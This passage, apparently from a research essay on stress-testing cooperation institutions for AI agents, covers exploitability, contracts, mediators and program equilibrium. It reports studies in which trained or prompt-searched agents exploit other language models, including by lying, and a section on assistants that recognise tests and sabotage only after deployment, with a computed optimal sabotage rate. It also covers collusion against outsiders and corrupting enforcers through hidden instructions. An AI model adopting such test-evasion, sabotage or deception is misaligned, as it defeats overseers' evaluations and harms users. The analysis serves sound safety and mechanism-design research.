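where u is player i's payoff, s is its present strategy, and the maximum is over every strategy s′ it could use instead. The next table gives the exploitability of steady cooperation against three partners, with a continuation probability of 0.8.

| What the partner does | Steady cooperation earns | Best response earns | Exploitability |
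|---|---|---|---|
| always cooperates | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| defects for ever after two defections in a row | 10 | 12.8 | 2.8 |
| defects for ever after one defection | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Like the ten-week log, a trial without defections can't show which of these partners an agent faces. The host also needs to know the players' earnings as well as their exploitability, because mutual defection has an exploitability of 0.

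An exact calculation soon becomes impractical. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, a partner could face 349,525 different histories, and the host would need to know the partner's response to each. If agents can also send free-form messages, there are too many histories to list. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart et al., 2020) describes the same problem in poker. Researchers could only just compute exploitability for a two-player version with about 10¹⁴ decision points, and could not do so for one with about 10¹⁶⁰.

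### Searching for a best response

Timbers and colleagues instead train an opponent to exploit the agent they want to test. Because that agent's behaviour stays fixed, the opponent can treat it as part of the environment and learn by ordinary reinforcement learning, combined with a search over future moves. The opponent's winnings are a lower bound on what a perfect opponent could win.

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to language models in a bargaining game. In each round, two players privately receive rock, paper or scissors, and the winner values each coin at 10 points while the other values it at 1. They exchange messages, and then each proposes how many coins to take. A 7-billion-parameter model, trained only on its own reward, played against a fixed GPT-OSS-120B set to low reasoning effort. After about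 50 training steps, it began to exploit the larger model, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock. A searcher that can practise against its target therefore doesn't have to be larger than the target.

The same training produced cooperation when the opponent was an agent that Piche and colleagues had taught to reciprocate. The rules were the same in both cases, so the first exploit depended on how GPT-OSS-120B played. A host that finds an exploit still has to find out whether better partners could have prevented it under the existing rules.

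A search can use fewer resources by changing only the opponent's prompt. In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) repeatedly generated new versions of a prompt, tested each against the target, and kept the highest-earning versions. In one game, two players negotiated how to divide 100 points. If they reached a deal, 30 points were deducted from each player's share, so their combined profit was 40 points. Without a deal, both got 0.

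The original opponent earned between 20 and 22 points on average against each of six models, about half the profit. After the search it earned between 39 and 65. A deal creates only 40 points of profit, so five of the six models lost money on average. GPT-OSS-120B lost at least 25 points a game, and the sixth model, GPT-5.2, was left with less than 1 point. Again the weakness lay mainly in the players, because free bargaining lets an agent avoid any loss by rejecting offers below its costs.

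### Why an empty search proves little

Researchers can replay and check an exploit once they find it, but if they find none, they may just have searched poorly. Timbers and colleagues tested their method, which trains an opponent to exploit a given strategy, on simple poker strategies whose exploitability they could calculate exactly. Against a player that always calls, the trained opponent found 69 per cent of the possible gain, while an older method with built-in poker knowledge found 99 per cent. Against a player that moves at random, the trained opponent found 99 per cent and the older method 65. A host that used only one of these methods would have underestimated the exploitability of one of the two players by about a third.

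The invented example assumed that an institution that depends on agents' weakness has a 0.2 probability of surviving the search. A host can estimate this probability by planting known gaps in similar institutions and counting how many the search misses. In the invented worlds of Liu and colleagues, the better of the two methods missed about 40 per cent of the planted loopholes. With 0.4 in place of 0.2, surviving the search raises confidence in the institution to 71 per cent rather than 83. Even 71 per cent may be too high, because people can plant only the kinds of gap they have thought of.

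### Telling agents what they could gain

Telling agents about a profitable deviation can help show whether they cooperate because they are unable to spot it or because they are disposed to cooperate. If agents stop cooperating in week ten once somebody points out that it is the last week, they probably hadn't noticed that before. If they understand the point and still cooperate, disposition is the more likely explanation.

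Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) came close to running this test in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*. Their agents, based on Gemini Pro, bid for shares of a network's capacity and paid what they bid. In the two-player version, one agent valued the whole capacity at 2 points. If both agents bid 0.5, that agent got half the capacity and a profit of 0.5. If both bid 0.1, it got the same share and a profit of 0.9.

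When agents were told to maximise their profit in the current round only, they played best responses and reached the equilibrium. They moved close to the best joint outcome when they were given ten rounds, an explanation of the benefit of lower bids, and suggestions for how to signal and retaliate. The first result shows that the agents could calculate a best response, so inability to do the arithmetic can't explain their cooperation.

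But the two prompts gave the agents different goals as well as different information. A cleaner test would keep the ten-round goal and add only the fact that the best response to a bid of 0.1 is about 0.35, which earns 1.2 points instead of 0.9. An agent that used this fact only in the last round would have been cooperating because it expected retaliation, while one that never used it would be showing a disposition to cooperate.

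Correcting an agent's mistake works in the same way. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) quotes a Gemini model playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a 75 per cent chance of ending after each round. Gemini chose to cooperate after calculating that the game would last 4 rounds on average, when the right answer was 1.33. With 3 points for mutual cooperation, 5 for a lone defector and 1 for mutual defection, four rounds of cooperation earn 12 points, while constant defection earns 8 if the partner retaliates permanently. Over 1.33 rounds, cooperation earns 4 points and defection earns 5.33. An experimenter could give Gemini the right figure and see whether it still cooperates.

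Agents may also take such information as a hint about what the experimenter wants. To check for this, the experimenter could tell another group of agents about a deviation that wouldn't benefit them, such as defecting in the first round against a partner that will retaliate. If agents make both deviations equally often, they are following suggestions rather than pursuing their own gain.

### Testing a ladder of models

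A host can repeat its trial with weaker and stronger models to see whether cooperation falls as ability rises. It needs to measure strategic ability separately, because a newer model may not be a much better strategist. The 25 models in Affonso's study all scored between 0.54 and 0.90 for strategic depth, while their cooperation ranged from 1.5 to 71.5 per cent. A fall in cooperation between models may therefore reflect differences in training more than differences in skill.

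The tests also have to include strong enough models. Teo suggests that backward induction may appear only in models larger than the Qwen ones, which showed no last-round defection. A host that tested only the Qwen models would have seen no worrying trend. For the same reason, a flat trend up to today's best model doesn't rule out a sudden drop with the next one.

Testing several models also guards against mistaking a model's strengths for those of the institution. In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) gave AI buyers and sellers the same values and costs under five market rules. Three of the rules appear below, with the share of possible gains from trade that each model's agents achieved. In a call market, software matches the highest sealed bids with the lowest asking prices. In a continuous double auction, agents arrive one at a time and can accept a standing offer or post a new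 one. In bilateral bargaining, each randomly matched pair exchanges one proposal.

| Rule | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| call market | 98.2% | 63.8% | 100.0% |
| continuous double auction | 89.1% | 81.4% | 35.2% |
| bilateral bargaining | 57.1% | 33.2% | 81.0% |

A host that tested only Gemini would prefer bargaining to the continuous auction, while one that tested only Claude would prefer the auction. Chupilkin concludes that researchers should evaluate each combination of model and institution. The study used one set of values and costs, so its exact percentages may not hold in other markets.

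### Changing the horizon and the signals

Changing the stated length of a game can show whether agents respond to the future at all, provided theory predicts different behaviour at the lengths tested. Tewolde and colleagues found that cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma hardly changed when the continuation probability was 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9. All three values are above 1/2, the threshold below which a best responder should stop cooperating, so agents that reason well could also have behaved the same way each time. A value below the threshold, such as 0.3, would have been a better test.

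Agents also have to know and understand the game's length. Those in the game that Pechon-Elkins and Chun re-examined didn't know it. Models can also misjudge the length even when the prompt states the probability of stopping, as Gemini did. Asking agents how many rounds they expect would reveal such mistakes, though it might also prompt them to think about the end of the game.

A host can test an institution that relies on signals by replacing them with noise, as Kundu and colleagues did with random similarity scores. To test reputation the same way, the host could secretly shuffle the agents' records. If cooperation continues, the records weren't sustaining it. If it stops, the agents do use the content of the records, but they may still believe false ones. To find out, the host would also have to introduce an agent that earns more by falsifying its record and see whether the others notice.

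### Mixed groups and experienced agents

Trials in which every agent runs the same model can't show whether strong agents will exploit weak ones. The host should put strong and weak agents in the same trial and compare what each group earns, because a good average can hide large differences, as it did under contracts in the trials by Tewolde and colleagues. The host should also vary the share of strong agents, since credulous or honest agents may be worst off when only some of the others have upgraded.

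Training an agent specifically to exploit the others can reveal weaknesses that adding a strong model would miss. In a small version of poker, Timbers and colleagues found that a strong general-purpose player won 0.72 points a game from a poorly trained agent, while opponents trained specifically against that agent won about 2.2. A strong model that plays sensibly against everybody may never try the move that would do serious damage to a particular partner.

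With experience, agents can find strategies that they miss when they first play. Piche and colleagues trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on their own rewards while they played against themselves. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, all of them cooperated some of the time at first, then moved towards always defecting.

That result doesn't prove that repetition works only when agents are weak strategists. The models that learned to defect earned 1 point a round, while models trained to reciprocate earned almost 3. So agents that learn separately can get stuck in mutual defection even when a better equilibrium exists. A host that sees cooperation collapse during training should check whether defectors earned more than they would have by cooperating with a reciprocator. If they didn't, the agents learned badly, and the rules may still be sound.

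What agents learn also depends on their partners. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) reports that an agent can steer another language model's learning, either to exploit it or to make both better off. The experiments covered only two-player games with two actions per player and no conversation. Even so, they suggest that a host should let agents learn from several kinds of partner before it trusts the result.

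### Agents that recognise a trial

An agent that knows it is in a trial may behave better than it will after deployment. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) analyses this problem using the example of a developer that gives a coding assistant 1,000 test tasks. If the developer finds no sabotage, it lets users run the assistant 10,000 times. The developer initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the assistant is misaligned, here meaning that it prefers to write insecure code once deployed.

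If a misaligned assistant sabotaged each task with a fixed probability of 1 per cent, it would pass all the tests only about once in 23,000 attempts, so a clean record would be strong evidence against such sabotage. But a strategic assistant that recognises tests can comply with all of them and sabotage every task afterwards, and a clean record would be no evidence against that.

An assistant that can't tell tests from real work has to use the same probability of sabotage, p, in both. In the simplest case, it maximises

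(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ × 10,000p,

which is its chance of passing multiplied by the number of real tasks it would sabotage. The best choice is a p of about 1 in 1,000. The assistant then has a 37 per cent chance of passing, after which it sabotages about ten tasks. Testing catches it more often than not, and limits the damage when it doesn't.

More tests don't always help. Suppose the assistant occasionally sees a sign that could appear only in real work. If such a sign is likely enough after deployment, the assistant's best plan may be to comply until it sees one. An assistant that follows this plan will pass any number of tests that lack such a sign.

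The same reasoning applies to the fishing quota. An agent that has discovered it can register twice gains nothing by doing so in a simulated season, and would give the host a chance to close the loophole. If it recognizes the simulation and cares about real catches, it will wait. The trial's log would then look exactly like one from agents that never thought of registering twice. A search for loopholes can fail in the same way as an ordinary trial, if the searching agent recognizes the test and would rather keep the loophole secret. An equilibrium calculation doesn't have this problem, because no agent takes part in one.

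This danger is greatest with agents that pursue the same goal before and after deployment. In 2025, Kovařík and colleagues called models' scores on tests of situational awareness unimpressive, but expected them to improve. They also pointed out that a system can defeat a test without having intentions. Volkswagen programmed its cars to detect emissions tests and switch to a cleaner mode, and somebody could similarly program a trading agent to detect tests and change its behavior.

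A host can make trials harder to recognise by using real tasks and removing obvious clues. Piche and colleagues, for instance, left out the name of the prisoner's dilemma and called its actions A and B. It is unclear whether test designers can keep ahead of agents. Some critics think testing will fail completely with far more capable systems and create a false sense of safety until then. Kovařík and colleagues consider the evidence for this inconclusive and want more research on it.

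### What a mechanism card should record

Tewolde proposes that designers publish a "mechanism card" for each institution, like the model cards in which AI companies describe a model's purpose, testing and limits. The card would list the infrastructure the institution needs, its formal model and guarantees, the version researchers tested, and its performance, including any safety failures. The version matters because contracts, for example, may have done well in the experiments partly thanks to the procedure for proposing and voting on them.

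The proposal belongs to a research agenda that Tewolde set out for the Cooperative AI Foundation. Two questions in the agenda are whether cooperation survives stronger agents without leaving weaker ones open to exploitation, and whether institutions that support useful cooperation also make it easier for agents to collude against third parties.

The four proposed headings might not expose a weakness-dependent institution. A card for the ten-week database could truthfully report full cooperation and no observed failures. It would need further entries, shown here with invented test results:

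| Additional entry | Ten-week database |
|---|---|
| agents' versions, reasoning settings and goals | two copies of one chat model, each told to maximise its own points |
| most profitable known deviation | skip week ten, for a gain of 1 point |
| cost to the other agent | 2 points |
| behaviour after learning of the deviation | both agents skip week ten |
| search for other deviations | 1,000 attempts; the same method found 14 of 20 planted gaps |
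| actions that the test software ruled out | running the script on an empty table |
| cooperation in week ten as ability rises | falls from 100 to 20 per cent within one model family |
| event that requires a new test | any user installs a stronger model |

The entry on actions that the software ruled out would show a buyer which loopholes the trial could never have revealed. The behaviour of informed agents is the most direct evidence of whether an institution depends on its agents being weak strategists, and the host could obtain it with just one more trial.

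### Retesting and revising

A host might reply that it doesn't need a permanent institution. It could use whatever works with current agents and replace it later, as lawmakers amend rules when people find gaps. Until then, the institution provides benefits even if it depends on the agents' weakness. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, recommend a cautious form of this approach to organisations that control all their own agents. They suggest starting with simulations, increasing exposure in stages and combining several kinds of evidence. But they concentrate on harm from unreliable agents, which they considered the main risk in 2025. A host that looks only for such harm may miss cooperation that depends on the agents' limits.

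Better searches, such as the tests of draft rules that Liu and colleagues propose, can allow some revisions to be made earlier. Many of the amendments their models anticipated were originally made after real exploitation and an official response. Wang and colleagues turned successful exploits into short rules for the target's prompt, after which most of the recorded attacks failed. The revised agent would still need a new search, because blocking old attacks doesn't rule out new ones.

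Revision comes too late if the damage happens faster than the host can respond. Suppose, with invented figures, that agents find a way to take 2 per cent of what remains in a shared fund of 1,000 points every hour. A host that stops them after three hours still has 941 points, while one that notices only at its weekly review, after a full week of losses, has 34. Some losses, such as the collapse of a fish stock, can't be reversed. An upgrade can also change thousands of agents on the same day if they all run on one developer's model, so the host may have no early cases to learn from.

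An agent that can tell when the stakes are high may also save its exploit until then, so a good record early in deployment would not reveal the exploit. By the time a host proposes a fix, some users may depend on the loophole, and if changing the rules requires their agreement, they have a reason to refuse.

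## Designs meant to hold against stronger players, and what they cost

A host can avoid some of this retesting by choosing rules under which even a perfect strategist would cooperate. Several such designs exist, but each relies on something outside the game, such as the ability to detect defection or collect payments. A stronger agent may attack what the design relies on instead of the rules.

### A contract that makes defection unprofitable

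Suppose two agents in the prisoner's dilemma sign a contract under which a lone defector must give its partner 1.5 points. The defector keeps 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 points and the partner gets 0 + 1.5 = 1.5. The table shows one agent's payoffs.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 1.5 |
| Agent defects | 1.5 | 1 |

The agent earns half a point more by cooperating in either case, so it doesn't have to predict what its partner will do.

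Now suppose the enforcer detects a lone defection only with probability p. Defecting against a cooperator earns 3 − 1.5p on average, which is no better than cooperating when

3 − 1.5p ≤ 2, that is, when p ≥ 2/3.

Against a defector, cooperating earns 1.5p on average and defecting earns 1, which gives the same threshold.

The value of p depends partly on how well the agents hide their defections. If the agents in a trial do this clumsily, the host may measure p at 0.95 and consider the contract safe. An agent that can hide half its defections lowers p to 0.5, and then earns 2.25 points on average by defecting against a cooperator. The contract therefore works only while agents are too weak to hide their defections well.

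A larger payment lowers the threshold. With a payment of F points, the threshold is p ≥ 1/F, so 10 points deters defection even if the enforcer catches only one defector in ten. But an agent may not have 10 points. A large payment also rewards false accusations. An agent that cooperates and makes its cooperating partner look like a defector earns 2 + F, which is 12 points instead of 3.5.

The contract takes effect only if both agents accept it. Tewolde and colleagues cite a proof by Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie (2005) that the prisoner's dilemma remains unsolved if each player can only commit to payments on its own. Some kinds of contract rule out every equilibrium in which the agents' total payoff is less than optimal, but they may divide the payoff very unequally.

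If a contract works, nobody ever pays. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, present this as an advantage, since a platform can steer its users with payments it never has to make. But a trial in which everybody cooperates doesn't show whether the enforcer can detect a defection or collect the money. A host can test both by planting an agent that defects on purpose.

### A mediator that nobody loses by using

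The mediator cooperates for both agents if both delegate, and defects on behalf of an agent that delegates alone. Each agent now has three options:

| Agent's choice | Partner delegates | Partner cooperates by itself | Partner defects by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| delegate | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| cooperate by itself | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| defect by itself | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating never earns less than either alternative, and it earns one point more than defecting if the partner also delegates. Game theorists call such a choice weakly dominant, with "weakly" referring to the ties in the other two columns.

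The mediator makes the agents' moves itself, so it doesn't need to detect defections or transfer points between agents, but it does need full control of those moves. For the shared database, it would have to hold the credentials for the maintenance work. An agent that delegated the upkeep and then deleted the results would be defecting in a way the mediator couldn't stop. The firms would also have to trust a third party with access to their systems.

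### What Theorem 1 guarantees

Both calculations are instances of Tewolde and colleagues' Theorem 1, by which repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts can each support cooperation in a subgame perfect equilibrium. The theorem covers any outcome a that every player prefers to an equilibrium s* of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, a is mutual cooperation and s* is mutual defection.

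The proof has the same structure for all four institutions. Players follow a until somebody deviates, then switch to s*. This threat is credible because s* is already an equilibrium. Under reputation, everybody starts with the label "good", and a player becomes "bad" only by departing from a when all its partners are good. A good player that punishes a bad partner by defecting therefore stays good and isn't punished for it later.

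Universal defection also remains an equilibrium, because an agent cannot do better than defecting if its partner will defect and refuse every contract or mediator.

Agents can escape the bad equilibrium more easily with contracts and mediators than through repeated play. In a repeated game, an agent that cooperates first loses a point if its partner defects. An agent that offers to sign a contract loses nothing if its partner refuses, and an agent that delegates to a mediator when its partner doesn't still earns what it would have earned by defecting. Able agents should therefore be more willing to try contracts and mediators when they doubt their partners. This may partly explain why those two institutions did best in mixed groups of models.

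### Endings that agents cannot foresee

Without an enforcer or mediator, a host can still draw lots after each round to decide whether there will be another. Cooperation can then be an equilibrium if the probability of another round is at least 1/2. The host can set the probability much higher to keep the arrangement going, and at 0.95 it lasts 20 rounds on average.

A known deadline removes this protection. Suppose the arrangement continues after each week with probability 0.95, but the database will close after 52 weeks at the latest. Cooperation then unravels from week 52 back to week 1, as it did in the ten-week arrangement. Leases, budgets and product lifetimes often impose such deadlines, so a host can't always leave the end date open.

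The agents must also be unable to predict the draw, and they must believe that it is real. Tewolde and colleagues told their agents that play would continue with a certain probability, but ran every repeated game for 15 rounds and gave later rounds less weight in the averages. This reduces random variation in the results, and it did no harm with agents that kept no memory of earlier games. An agent that had learned the true length would have known which round was last, so a host that used this procedure on a live platform would be relying on agents to believe what it told them.

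### Rules that even weak players can follow

A designer can aim for a rule under which each agent does best by reporting its preferences honestly, whatever the others report. Economists call such a rule strategy-proof. One example is the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose an agent values the item at 10 points. If it bids 8 instead of 10, it pays no less when it wins, and it misses a profit of 1 point when the highest rival bid is 9. If it bids 12, the result changes only when it wins at a price above 10, which is a loss.

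Strategy-proof rules should work better as agents become better strategists. Weak strategists may still lie, as many people did under deferred acceptance, because they have to compare a truthful report with a false one case by case to see that honesty is best.

Shengwu Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, proposed a stricter standard that removes this need. The honest strategy is obviously dominant if, compared with every other strategy, its worst possible result from the first point where the two differ is at least as good as the other's best possible result from that point.

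An auction with a rising price meets this standard. Suppose the price has reached 6 and the agent values the item at 10. Leaving is certain to earn 0, and staying until the price reaches 10 earns at least 0, so the agent doesn't have to think about its rivals. The second-price auction produces the same winner and price when bidders play well, but it doesn't meet the standard, because a bid of 8 might win at a price of 1, for a profit of 9, while an honest bid of 10 might lose and earn nothing. In Li's laboratory experiment, people followed the best strategy significantly more often under obviously strategy-proof rules than under rules that were only strategy-proof.

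Li's test also applies to the prisoner's dilemma with a contract. The smallest payment that passes is 1.5, at which cooperating earns at least 1.5 points and defecting earns at most 1.5. At 1.2, cooperation is still the best response to either move, but it could earn as little as 1.2 while defection could earn as much as 1.8, so an agent that doesn't compare case by case might defect. Imperfect detection creates the same problem, since an undetected defection could earn 3 points.

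The mediator fails Li's test because delegating could earn as little as 1 point and defecting as much as 3, even though delegating is never worse against any given partner. This could explain why GPT-4o often didn't delegate when it would have gained by doing so, but the trial didn't test this explanation.

Obviously strategy-proof rules can achieve less than other strategy-proof rules. Itai Ashlagi and Yannai Gonczarowski (2018) proved that no obviously strategy-proof rule can guarantee a stable matching in general, so a designer who wants that guarantee must accept a rule that weak players may misunderstand. Neither strategy-proofness nor obvious strategy-proofness covers actions the designer did not list, such as bidding under a second name.

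### Commitments that another program can read

An agent that binds itself to cooperate unconditionally gives its partner a reason to defect. To be useful, a commitment has to depend on what the partner has committed to. Moshe Tennenholtz (2004) showed in *Program Equilibrium* how this could work if each player submits a program that reads the other's program before choosing a move.

Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Each player gets 2 points. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1 point, so neither gains by switching. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even though the players meet only once and have no enforcer to collect payments. It is also an equilibrium for both players to submit programs that always defect.

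This program is fragile, because a single extra space in the partner's code makes it defect. *Robust Program Equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2019) proposed a program that responds to the partner's behaviour instead of the text of its code. With a small probability ε it cooperates. Otherwise it simulates what the partner would do against it and copies that move. The small chance of cooperating without a simulation prevents two such programs from simulating each other forever.

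Against this program, a partner that always defects earns 3 points with probability ε and 1 point otherwise, for an average of 1 + 2ε. A partner that always cooperates earns 2, so cooperation is at least as good when ε ≤ 1/2. The partner can cooperate without copying any text.

These commitments require that each player sees the program that will make the decision, and that nobody can replace it afterwards. Language models fit these requirements badly. An agent can read its partner's prompt, but the partner's behaviour also depends on billions of weights, which developers often keep secret and nobody can interpret just by reading. Simulating the partner avoids the need to interpret its weights, but a strategic model that recognised the simulation could cooperate there and defect in the real game.

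Openness also lets strong agents search another agent's badly written published program for inputs that make it cooperate when it shouldn't. Tewolde and colleagues mention games with readable programs as a possible extension of their experiments but have not yet tested them.

### What a contract cannot tell apart

Even an honest and competent enforcer can apply only the terms of the contract and the evidence it has. Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) use the economic theory of incomplete contracts in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* to argue that this limit causes a loss no set of incentives can remove.

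They give the example of two firms whose agents develop software together. A contract can punish an agent that contributes nothing, but it can't tell high effort from low. Huang and colleagues have a formula for adding hidden effort to a prisoner's dilemma. Applied to the payoffs used here, it gives an agent the following points when both agents formally cooperate:

| | Partner makes high effort | Partner makes low effort |
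|---|---|---|
| Agent makes high effort | 1.83 | 1.58 |
| Agent makes low effort | 2.00 | 1.50 |

The total is highest, at 3.67 points, when both agents make a high effort. But each agent would then gain by making less effort. In the best equilibrium, one makes a high effort and the other a low one, for a total of 3.58. The contract can't correct this because it must treat all four cases the same way.

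The general theorem concerns contracts that can't distinguish some of the situations that may arise. It assumes that under every available mechanism there is some chance of a situation where no outcome with the highest total is an equilibrium. Expected welfare, meaning the total payoff, then falls short of the best possible by at least

p_min × γ,

where p_min is the probability of the least likely situation and γ is the smallest amount by which any inferior outcome falls short. The result follows almost directly from the assumption, so its importance depends on how often the assumption holds. The bound can also be very small. In the example above, the loss is about 2 per cent.

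Huang and colleagues prove that the assumption holds in two cases that matter to a host. In the first, defection leaves exactly the same evidence as cooperation. In the second, payments are capped below what an agent gains by defecting, which is 1 point in the dilemma used here. They accept that the assumption fails if a contract can describe everything relevant, or if payments are unlimited and depend on the right outcome. Both versions of the abstract reflect this narrower scope. One says that no "realistic" mechanism can remove the loss, and the conference version of *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* says that no "common" one can.

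Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole objected in 1999 that parties who can't describe future events may still be able to forecast what they will gain or lose. A contract that refers to those payoffs could then achieve as much as one that describes the events, provided the parties can commit not to renegotiate it. Other economists doubt that real parties can make such a commitment or handle such complex contracts. More capable agents might handle the complexity more easily, but that alone wouldn't stop them from renegotiating.

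### The case for agents that value others' payoffs

Huang and colleagues conclude that agents must also be prosocial, meaning that they give weight to the total payoff as well as their own. In their model an agent maximises

uᵢ + λW,

where uᵢ is its own payoff, W is the total and λ is the weight. In the prisoner's dilemma used here, cooperating costs the agent 1 point and raises the total by 1. The agent therefore cooperates when λ is at least 1, whatever its partner does. That is also the problem: against a selfish partner it gets 0 points and the partner gets 3.

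The experiments compared agents told to maximise their own payoff, agents told to maximise the group's total, and agents given neither instruction. For the prisoner's dilemma with hidden effort, the next table gives the share of games that reached the highest possible total, averaged over five models.

| Contract | Told to be selfish | Neither instruction | Told to maximise the total |
|---|---|---|---|
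| none | 0% | 9% | 100% |
| agreed but not enforced | 10% | 89% | 100% |
| enforced by software | 39% | 87% | 100% |

The right-hand column mostly shows that models follow the instruction to maximise the total, which removes the dilemma. The middle column is more useful to a host. Agents with neither instruction did as well under an unenforced contract as under an enforced one, so a trial with them would suggest that enforcement is a waste of money. But without enforcement, selfish agents reached the best outcome in only 10 per cent of games. An unenforced contract is not binding, and it worked only because of the agents' dispositions or credulity.

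Enforcement helped with selfish agents, but they began defecting in ways the contract didn't cover. They formally cooperated in 82 per cent of games but often put in little effort. Their payoffs were 63 per cent of what prosocial agents earned without a contract.

Contracts also had drawbacks in a fishing simulation. When the fish regrew at a predictable rate, enforced contracts lengthened the stock's average survival from 6.2 to 8.3 months among selfish agents. But the agents set catch limits far too low, and efficiency fell from 0.84 to 0.65 on a scale where 1 means taking all the stock could sustain. When a contract was clearly inefficient, they renegotiated it in only 12 per cent of rounds. Better strategists should set better limits, so part of this loss may disappear.

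An institution that relies on prosocial agents depends on how they were trained rather than on their being weak strategists. Huang and colleagues use choices in the ordinary dilemma to estimate λ at 4.1 or more for GPT-4o and close to 0 for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemma 4 31B and Grok 4.1 Fast. Only GPT-4o, the oldest of the five, would pass the threshold of 1. They acknowledge that a single selfish agent can ruin a prosocial group, and suggest that agents check each other's code for prosociality before working together. An instruction to be prosocial would be easy to find in a prompt, but its presence wouldn't prove that the model obeys it.

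The theorem gives a host reason to want prosocial agents, since they may do what the contract can't require. But it doesn't justify dropping the contract on a platform that anybody can join, because the contract still limits what a selfish newcomer can take.

### Harm to outsiders

An institution that makes agents cooperate may help them cheat somebody else. In the traveller's dilemma tested by Tewolde and colleagues, for example, two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5, and the "cooperative" outcome is that both charge 5. The sellers averaged 2.19 points without an institution, 4.00 with mediators and 4.13 with contracts. In a real market, much of that gain could come from customers, whose losses don't appear in the payoff table. Tewolde and colleagues warn about collusion in general and advise caution in using their results.

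A design that holds against strong strategists would make a cartel of agents harder to break, because its members would no longer gain by undercutting one another. Rules that are "obviously strategy-proof" offer some protection, since Li proved that no group of players can all gain by lying together under them. This fails if the players can pay each other afterwards, as when one bidder leaves an auction early in return for a share of the winner's savings. A platform that enforces payments between agents to support cooperation may therefore also enforce the payments that hold a cartel together.

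Madmon and Tennenholtz suggest including affected outsiders as players in the model. In the example of the two sellers, the host would count the customers' losses before approving a contract, but it would still have to know who the customers are and what they lose.

### Enforcers worth corrupting

Contracts and mediators can give agents a reason to corrupt the enforcer instead of defecting in the game. Suppose an agent plays 1,000 prisoner's dilemmas through one mediator. If it could secretly make the mediator defect for it while its partners kept cooperating, it would earn 3 points a game instead of 2. It would gain 1,000 points in total, so any bribe or break-in that took fewer points than that would be worthwhile. The gain grows with the number of games, so a mediator that is safe on a small platform may be worth attacking on a large one.

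A mediator that runs a short published program gives attackers fewer openings than one that is itself a language model, which agents might persuade or mislead with hidden instructions. But a short program can't judge whether an agent did the work properly, so the host has to choose between an enforcer that is hard to corrupt and one that can assess more kinds of behaviour. In some settings neither is available because, as Madmon and Tennenholtz point out, open-source and decentralised systems often have no authority that can impose payments.

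### When a weakness-dependent institution is worth using

Because of these drawbacks, simpler rules that work only with today's agents can still be worth using. People often use comparable institutions. A farmer may leave vegetables at the roadside with a box for the money, although anybody could take them without paying. The stall works because most customers are honest and few thieves find it worth the trouble, and it saves the farmer a shop assistant's wages. Some voting schemes similarly rely on how hard it is to compute which false ballot would benefit the voter.

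The farmer's risk is acceptable because the stall holds only one day's vegetables and a thief who empties it has to travel to the next one. Agents, by contrast, can copy a successful exploit across a platform within minutes.

A host can estimate whether the saving justifies the risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that enforcing contracts costs 60 points a week, while a simple rule produces the same cooperation at no cost. If the agents learn to exploit the rule, the host loses 1,000 points before it can switch to contracts. Let h be the chance that this happens in the coming week. Keeping the simple rule for that week is worthwhile when

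(1 − h) × 60 ≥ h × 1,000, that is, when h is at most about 5.7 per cent.

If the possible loss is 100,000 points, h, the chance of failure, must be below 0.06 per cent. No trial of ordinary length could show that failure is that unlikely, so a host with much at stake should pay for enforcement. A host should also pay for it if the damage can't be undone.

The host can make the calculation more favourable by capping how much agents can win or lose in a week. This limits the damage even if the host doesn't know which exploit will cause it. The cap has to apply to all of an owner's agents combined, or the owner can multiply it by registering more of them.

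An expiry date helps after launch. If the rule lapses automatically unless a new test supports it, users who profit from a loophole can't preserve the rule just by blocking a vote to change it. The rule should also lapse when any participant upgrades its model, because h may jump then and a fixed date alone could leave the host exposed for months.

To know when an upgrade has happened, the host has to control which agents take part. It could admit only versions it has tested together, in the mixtures that will occur. Madmon and Tennenholtz show what such limits can achieve with an example in which two firms choose agents to bargain for them, and one firm can give its agent a tool that looks up market prices. Banning the tool raises the firms' total payoff from 7.80 to 8.47, although the payoff of the firm that loses the tool falls slightly, from 3.90 to 3.85. They also warn that bans on legitimate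 tools may hold back innovation and encourage evasion. An owner may also get around a list of admitted versions by claiming to run one model and using another.

The host of the shared database could meet these conditions. It serves two agents, knows which models they run, and risks only a few points a week. It could keep the ten-week rule while both firms use the chat models it has tested. It could also have both firms sign a contract that takes effect as soon as either one changes its model. A public marketplace that accepts any agent can't detect such a change, so it would need the contract from the first day.
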